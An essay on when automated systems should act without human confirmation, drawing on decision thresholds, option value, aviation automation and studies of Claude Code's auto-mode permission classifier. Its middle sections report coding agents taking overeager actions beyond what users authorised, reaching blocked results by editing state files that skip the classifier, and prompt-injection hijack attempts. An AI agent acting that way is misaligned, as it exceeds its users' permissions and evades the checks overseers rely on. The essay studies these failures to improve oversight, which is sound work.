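Suppose one suspicious event in a thousand is a real attack. The software misses 2% of attacks and wrongly acts on 1% of harmless events, while analysts miss 20% of attacks but wrongly act on only 0.2% of harmless events. If the response is to isolate a laptop, the software's mistakes cost about $3 per event and the analysts' about $10. If the response is to wipe the laptop, the software's mistakes cost about $201 per event and the analysts' about $50. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the better choice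 changes only because wrongly wiping a laptop costs more than wrongly isolating it.

Sometimes the reviewer doesn't answer. Under a confirmation rule, a real attack then causes the full loss. A veto window limits that loss to the damage done during the delay, but adds losses from false actions. For isolating the laptop, the veto window has the lower expected loss if p is above about 0.6%.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes computer simulations of an emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant. The simulations compared three arrangements: the system acts only after the operator confirms, acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, or acts automatically and then reports to the operator. The veto arrangement gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, while automatic action placed the least mental workload on the operator. The best arrangement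 therefore depended on whether speed or workload mattered more.

### When no time remains to ask

As d approaches 1, nearly all the damage occurs before anyone can answer. With the figures for isolating the laptop, asking never has the lowest expected loss once d exceeds about 0.9. If d is exactly 1, the expected loss from asking is pL + c, which is more than from doing nothing. The choice is then between acting and not acting, as in Horvitz's version without a dialogue, and the thresholds become 0.4% for isolating the laptop, 29% for wiping it and 67% for isolating the server.

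An aircraft accelerating for take-off can reach the point where acting is better than asking first within seconds. If an engine fails, the standard rule is to abort the take-off below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and begin to stop the aircraft. According to Inagaki, pilots were still aborting take-offs inappropriately and running off the runway every year.

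In Inagaki's probability model, the sensor can raise false alarms and the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate. A burst tyre or a bird strike, for example, can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. In between, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

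A moment's hesitation about aborting a takeoff matters little at low speed, when plenty of runway remains, but near V1 it can use up the last chance to stop safely. If no one acts, the aircraft keeps accelerating and will soon have to take off. A request for confirmation would use up the time in which the answer could be useful.

Inagaki also considered how pilots could keep the decision throughout. The usual alert, "Engine failure", means stop if the plane has not reached V1 and continue if it has, so the pilot must work out which applies while under pressure. His analysis showed that the display would have to show "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer.

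*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a system that warns a driver to brake with one that brakes automatically. Either can prevent a crash only if it detects both that the road ahead is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. A warning also requires the driver to respond. If the system detects 95% of such emergencies and drivers respond properly to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent 76% of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 95%.

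The braking and warning systems also make the same number of mistakes on a safe road, but mistaken braking may cause a rear-end collision, while a mistaken warning mainly annoys the driver and weakens trust. Waiting for more evidence could reduce these mistakes, but it would harm the warning system more because the driver would have less time to respond.

Drivers may object to automatic action even when it makes them safer. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked a dangerous lane change. One alternative is to stiffen the steering wheel but let the driver change lanes by pushing harder. This prevents fewer crashes than a complete block, but it reduces F because the driver can overrule a mistake immediately. The computer never made mistakes in these experiments,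 so they don't show how drivers would react after several false interventions.

### What waiting can be worth

Economists studying environmental damage have shown that an irreversible decision can be worth postponing if the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Investment decisions under uncertainty*). The gain from keeping the choice open is called the option value of delay.

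*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with a piece of land that someone can permanently develop now or later. Suppose developing it now brings a benefit of 5 today and 22 later, for a total of 27. Preserving it brings nothing today and is equally likely to bring 0 or 40 later.

A planner who replaces this uncertain benefit with its average, 20, will build now. But a planner who waits will learn which value is correct, then build if it is 0 and preserve the land if it is 40. Waiting is therefore worth half of 22 plus half of 40, which is 31. The chance to learn adds 9 to the 22 that the planner would expect from waiting without learning anything. In general, this gain is:

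E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

Here E means the expected value. The gain is never negative, because a planner who learns the true values can still make the same choice as before. Henry, who considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, proved that planners who use averages this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

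Option value alone doesn't determine whether to ask first, because waiting also has drawbacks. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of preserving the land once learning is taken into account. In the example, the value of learning is 9, but the planner gains only 4 by waiting (31 instead of 27). Fisher adds that delay has option value only if the decision-maker learns from it and can still change course. Asking an analyst who is asleep, or who approves everything, provides neither new information nor a real chance to change course.

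Wiping a laptop resembles building on the land. Suppose p is 50%. Wiping immediately has an expected cost of $10,000, and doing nothing costs $25,000. If the attack did no damage during the wait, asking would cost only $20. If 30% of the damage occurred during the wait, asking would cost $7,520 and still be the cheapest option. If half the damage occurred during the wait, asking would cost $12,520, which is more than wiping immediately. The analyst learns the same amount in each case, but the company loses more when more of the damage occurs during the wait.

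Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) describes the same conflict in pollution policy. Money spent on equipment to reduce pollution may be unrecoverable, which favours waiting for better evidence, but damage to an ecosystem may also be permanent, which favours acting now. The overall effect depends on the size of each and on what remains uncertain. The economist Charles Sims notes that the unrecoverable costs of a policy often have the larger effect in such models. That result doesn't necessarily apply to ransomware, which can cause most of its damage within minutes.

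A cheap, reversible action can avoid much of this conflict. The software can isolate the laptop immediately and then ask whether to wipe it. If isolation stops the attack, the expected cost at p = 50% is $120 ($100 for mistaken isolation plus $20 for the question), compared with $7,520 for asking before doing anything. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user choose the day.

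### Rare disasters, uncertain estimates and other people's losses

Average costs are a poor guide when one loss could destroy the organisation. If an attack on the server would cost $50 million, the threshold for isolating it falls to about 0.7%. At that threshold, the company would isolate the server by mistake about 150 times for each real attack, at a total cost of $15 million. This may be cheaper on average than asking, but the company might run out of money before the first real attack. On the other hand, a low long-run average cost does not help a company that could not survive the attack.

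Sheridan and Parasuraman therefore also discuss criteria other than expected value. A company could first limit the probability of a ruinous loss, whether from an attack or from its own response, and then choose the cheapest rule within that limit. This still requires an estimate of how often disasters happen, and a company that has never had one has little data. If it can't tell whether p is 0.1% or 1%, it doesn't know whether the alert is above or below the 0.7% threshold.

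An engineer needs a better estimate of p only when the range of plausible values includes a threshold. If p lies between 2% and 20%, for example, the whole range is above the threshold for isolating the laptop and below the threshold for wiping it, so both decisions are clear. If the software must decide immediately, it can use the average of the plausible values, because the expected costs change linearly with p. If it can wait and learn, Henry's objection to using averages applies.

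Multiplying the average loss by the average share that occurs during the wait can also understate the damage, because the fastest attacks may be the most damaging. Suppose half of all attacks cost $10,000, with 10% of the damage occurring during the wait, and the other half cost $90,000, with 50% occurring during the wait. The average loss is still $50,000 and the average share is still 30%, but the average damage during the wait is $23,000, not $15,000. This lowers the threshold for wiping from 57% to 46%. Engineers should estimate the damage during the wait directly where they can.

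The company may also leave other people's losses out of its estimates. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private decision-makers invest more than is best for society when their projects harm the environment. Automated responses could create the same problem. If isolating a server by mistake costs its owner $5,000 and its customers $95,000, an owner who counts only the $5,000 will act without asking above 25%. Counting everyone's losses raises the threshold to 87%. Conversely, if most of the harm from stolen records falls on patients or customers, an owner who ignores it will underestimate L and wait too long.

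Including these losses corrects the threshold but does not compensate anyone for them. The customers may still suffer most of the harm from a mistake while the owner gets most of the benefit of a fast response. An owner who relies on the full calculation should therefore decide in advance how to compensate the people harmed. The owner also should not automate actions that could cause harm no payment could make up for just because the average loss is small.

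## Do people catch mistakes when they are asked to confirm?

Confirmation prevents harm only if the person notices that something is wrong. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, people approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands mixed in with routine ones. An automatic check let through 11% of the same commands.

### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment Anthropic ran before changing the default, comparing two modes of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user before doing either. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier checks proposed actions and makes most of these decisions for the user.

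Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more earlier requests, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as they receive more of them. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Overall,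 they came close to approving everything, which would make asking for confirmation a burden with no benefit.

Having a person check every command the classifier let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked in this experiment from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16.

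Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a single command. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users' settings are more revealing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

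### Was the comparison fair?

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it had a commercial interest in the result because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would not harm them. Programmers working on their own projects might check a command more carefully because it could delete their work, or less carefully because they would be thinking about the work.

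The published account omits how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked. Without those figures, the catch rates are hard to interpret, since a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The account also omits whether the dangerous command's position was randomized. If it wasn't, some of the drop from 17% to 5% may reflect differences between testers. For example, those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking fastest from the start.

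Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Harm scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

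These people were doing real work, so the objection about the artificial environment doesn't apply. But they had chosen their own mode, and those with riskier jobs may have preferred manual approval. The two results are therefore good evidence that the classifier is better than a typical user at spotting an obviously dangerous command, but not that it is better than a careful one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

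### Why people miss things

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on people who work with automated systems. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. A programmer who has to judge a command while solving another problem is in that position.

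People may review an agent's actions less carefully when it makes fewer mistakes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies showing that people can't keep up effective attention for hours while waiting for rare events. The review also reports that operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

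Often the request also doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, in some cases because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but a user who approves it allows everything in the script to run.

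People who have only been approving actions may also be slow to repair a mistake. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a simulated control task at different levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. While it worked, it helped people most when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

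Confirmation does not avoid this problem, because the machine still carries out the approved action. An undo plan that relies on an administrator's skill may therefore work when the system is installed and fail a year later. The experiment used one simulated task and did not test undo commands, so its result supports rehearsing the undo regularly but cannot be used to estimate the delay.

### How the classifier decides

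Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three steps:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do narrow types of command that the user has already allowed. Auto mode suspends broader permissions, such as one to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later in the version history.
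3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. A first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before giving the final answer.

The first two steps let the agent act alone when its actions change nothing or leave a record that people can inspect. In the third step, the classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as irreversibly destroying data, sending data outside the organisation, or changing shared systems.

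The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could bias it toward a bad decision, or the tools' output, which could contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually causes one retry. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

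Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its staff's agents, artificial attempts to send data out, and real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Attempts to send data out missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
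| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to a shared project), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the recorded history. Asking for a clean-up isn't consent to an action that could do such widespread damage. The classifier can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

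The company has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work. It also commissioned 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode with hidden instructions, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval but asks for more independent evidence on these attacks. He suggests a harder case, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a normal-looking setup command that steals data.

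Auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Why an outside test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but deliberately left open which targets the agent could touch, how many, or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key and found that auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the key allowed.

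Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. A version history can restore such a file, but restoring it may not undo what the system did in response to the edit.

Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workloads were so different. Anthropic's 52 examples came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Ji and colleagues wrote their tasks to be ambiguous about exactly what the classifier judges least reliably.

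A later test on the same tasks found that the automatic checks missed forbidden actions mainly because the rules were unstated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The checks missed 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't mention that the key allowed it to delete only the user's own.

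The best argument for asking a person is that the user knows whose files she meant, and no classifier can work that out from a request that doesn't specify the owner. Anthropic's experiment did not test this advantage, because its dangerous commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them.

The user can also supply the missing information in advance. Yang and colleagues added a statement to each request saying where the agent could act, whose items it could change, and which part of the software those items had to belong to. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they missed 8% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 20% in Qwen Code and 20% to 26% in Codex, and wrongly blocked no more than 3% of permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with these statements, they attempted no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, the statements came from the answer key, and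 users writing their own would probably forget some of the limits.

Codex's checker also showed how reversibility can mislead, since an action can be easy to undo even though the user has forbidden it. The checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the added statements, it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them. Its reasons for 15 of the 16 mentioned reversibility, limited scope or small scale.

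### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its task.

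One group was asked to approve or block every action. A second group was asked about only ten, including all seven that went too far, after a model had approved the rest. The first group blocked about 60% of those seven actions and the second about 54%, so there was no sign that fewer requests made people more careful.

The third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 10.9 requests on average but blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Having fewer requests didn't clearly save them time overall, because writing the rules also took time.

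Eighteen actions may be too few to cause much fatigue, so asking for confirmation less often could still help in longer sessions. Some of the actions were also debatable as mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it to.

A system can also make fewer requests by asking users to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But many who rejected a plan may have wanted a different design rather than seen any danger, so the figure doesn't show that approving plans prevents harm. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it.

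There is better evidence for checks partway through a task, at least for saving time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and correct their mistakes. Checks at calculated points during the task reduced the time to finish by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Catching a mistake early saves the agent from having to redo the steps that build on it.

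### Asking better questions

A request can also give the reviewer more information. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent copied raw invoices into the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each.

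| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

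Most of the improvement came from showing the relevant facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. People who rarely see a dangerous request would probably catch a smaller share of them. The volunteers also took about twice as long to answer the fuller requests as those with the short description, which matters when damage continues during the wait.

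If the request includes a machine's verdict, the reviewer may simply adopt it. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the verdict before forming a view no longer provides an independent check. An engineer could therefore have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the verdict. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which found that designs forcing people to think can reduce overreliance on AI advice. It is unknown whether this still works after a reviewer has handled hundreds of security alerts.

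A company can measure how much a reviewer misses by seeding real requests with harmless imitations of dangerous ones. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses an AI system's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses the system's own flaws more often, the checker and the system share blind spots. Anthropic's experiment was in effect one large seeded test, and a company could run a small one every month. Even 20 cases would usually distinguish a reviewer who catches 15% of dangers from one who catches 90%. However, none of these studies shows that seeding makes people more attentive.

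The evidence for veto windows, such as Inagaki's simulations of a nuclear plant, concerns speed, not whether people notice mistakes. Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight people before their main experiment, and six said that being able to take control of an agent at any time left them unsure when to check. A veto window at least gives people a set time to check, but it suits only actions that the system could safely take with nobody watching.

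## When may an aircraft act without its pilot?

A veto window only helps if someone is alert and has time to use it. A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a dive may have only seconds before impact, so the US Air Force lets some of its jets take control without the pilot's confirmation. On airliners, the crew makes most such decisions, and manufacturers must show regulators how severe each possible failure would be and how rarely it would happen.

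### Ground avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

Engineers first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed collision avoidance work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems, yet its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who got warnings too early ignored them or switched them off.

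The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting in 2014, flies the aircraft instead. Fabara and Air Force Magazine describe how it works:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map.
2. The software scans the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
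3. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover.
4. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot gets control back.

The third step lets the system wait. A jet diving at a hillside does not yet need intervention if a 5 g pull-up would still clear the hill. A rule based on a fixed altitude would act too early in a shallow dive or too late in a steep, fast one.

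To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots flew at the ground at many different dive and bank angles. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers set Auto GCAS to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, by which point a pilot in full control would almost certainly have pulled up. The delay makes a false alarm much less likely and has little downside as long as the recovery still works.

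The pilot still has some control. Converging arrows on the display and a sound warn the pilot just before the recovery starts, and the pilot can end the recovery at any time or disable the system. The pilot can also pull harder than the autopilot does. One pilot who did so reached 7 g and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have alone.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor, in another jet, repeatedly radioed "Two recover". With less than four seconds to impact, the aircraft rolled itself upright and climbed. The student had not responded to the instructor's calls, and a request for confirmation would not have helped either.

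Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave these figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures. An earlier AFRL count, in which the most recent save was in July 2020, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft.

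Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, so it has an interest in a high count. The accident record is better evidence, because the six warning systems had failed to improve it. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an effort to build open-source versions for other aircraft, reports no such accident to an F-16 with Auto GCAS in more than eight years. It also credits warning systems with saving many lives across aviation, so Burns's finding may not apply to aircraft whose pilots are less likely to black out.

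### Why preventing crashes comes last

Auto GCAS has to meet three requirements, which Shapiro lists in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation, and act only when a ground collision would otherwise happen.
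3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre the aircraft away from the ground.

Preventing crashes is the collision avoidance system's lowest priority. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011), written by people who helped develop the system, also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The main reason is that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it then prevents nothing. Suppose one design prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but a third of pilots turn it off, while another prevents 90% and every pilot leaves it on. The first would prevent 66% of crashes overall and the second 90%.

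A needless recovery is usually reversible, because the pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps an attack run. But Air Force Magazine notes that the pull-up could also cause a mid-air collision, which is irreversible. The laboratory therefore worked on combining Auto GCAS with a system that avoids other aircraft and can choose among nine manoeuvres.

If the system misses a real danger, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, unless he has started taking more risks because he trusts it. But a false action could kill a pilot who was in no danger. The first requirement may therefore make the system do nothing. The VAIL Project gives the example of Auto GCAS, which blocks itself from acting when the aircraft can't verify its sensors' reading of which way up it is, because a pull-up in the wrong direction would fly the aircraft into the ground.

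### Two airliners on a collision course

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the crew. If the danger grows, it issues an instruction such as "Climb" or "Descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

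The pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. The software allows the pilot five seconds to begin, which uses much of the warning time but leaves enough to get clear. When Auto GCAS acts, an F-16 pilot has less than one second left. An airliner also has two pilots, who are unlikely to have blacked out and may see something that TCAS can't detect, such as an aircraft without a working transponder.

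Relying on pilots to follow TCAS instructions can be dangerous, however. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend when their TCAS instruction was to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo Boeing 757 followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

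Since 2009, Airbus has offered a version that connects TCAS to the autopilot. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre while the crew watch, and they can disconnect it at any time. TCAS had already automated the choice of action, so the connection automates only carrying out the action, the last of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions. The connection removes the five-second delay and the risk that a startled pilot will pull too hard or go the wrong way.

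Airbus can justify this partly because the manoeuvre is gentle. A false action usually takes the aircraft a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, and the crew can fly back to it. Airbus could not justify a 5 g pull-up, because it would injure passengers and airliners are normally built to withstand only about 2.5 g in service.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its instructions by a method close to the cost comparison set out earlier. Its designers assigned costs to collisions, needless alerts and changes of instruction. A computer worked out in advance which instruction had the lowest expected cost in each of a very large number of situations, and the aircraft carries the results in a table. The airliner version leaves the flying to the crew or a connected autopilot. The version for large drones, ACAS Xu, can manoeuvre the aircraft itself, because a remote pilot's response may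 arrive late, or not at all if the radio link fails.

### How severe, and how often?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to consider what happens when each system fails, including by acting when it should not. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes and gives an acceptable average probability per flight hour for each.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
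|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few other people | About 1 in 10 million |
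| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Under a separate rule, the manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail, however reliable it is, and must show that no such failure would be catastrophic. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as for a failure that is physically implausible.

Reversibility does not appear in the table, but it affects the class. If the crew can correct a failure before it does serious harm, the manufacturer may be able to call it major instead of catastrophic, which makes the acceptable probability 10,000 times higher. To take credit for the crew's action in this way, the manufacturer has to verify three things:

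- The aircraft really does give the indication that the crew needs, in all the relevant conditions.
- The crew will recognise it.
- There is a reasonable expectation that they will do the right thing in time.

If a failure is recognisable and correcting it is not too much work, the manufacturer assumes in its analysis that the crew will correct it. The manufacturer does not have to estimate how often crews will fail to do so, because the FAA considers such estimates unfeasible at present.

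The assumption that crews will correct a fault is generous. Consider a fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew correct it. If crews succeed 99% of the time, the fault will destroy an aircraft once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of one catastrophe in a billion hours. To stay within that limit, crews could fail no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and few people are that reliable in a sudden emergency.

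### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made such an assumption about the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, uses flight data from the preliminary accident reports to explain what went wrong.

The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS adjusted the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

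In principle, pilots could easily stop or reverse the action with switches on the control wheel, or cut off electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches. MCAS would also undo its own adjustment once the measured angle fell, but it relied on a single sensor for that measurement. If the sensor was stuck at a high reading, MCAS did not undo the adjustment, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

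Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that the crew would recognise the movement and correct it immediately. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the test moved the stabiliser without reproducing the faulty sensor that might have caused it. The pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree and a stall warning that shakes the control column.

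After its own investigation, the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stall warning began as the aircraft left the runway, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this and briefly extended the flaps. After they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded each time but only partly countered the last few activations, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

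Each activation was reversible on its own, and the crew reversed one after another. The harm came from the repetition, which kept them busy while other alarms went off, until they failed to keep up. An undo test that runs an action only once would not have revealed this.

The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. That captain used the two switches to cut the power, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. He adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. Some crews could therefore recover, but Boeing's classification relied on every crew doing so.

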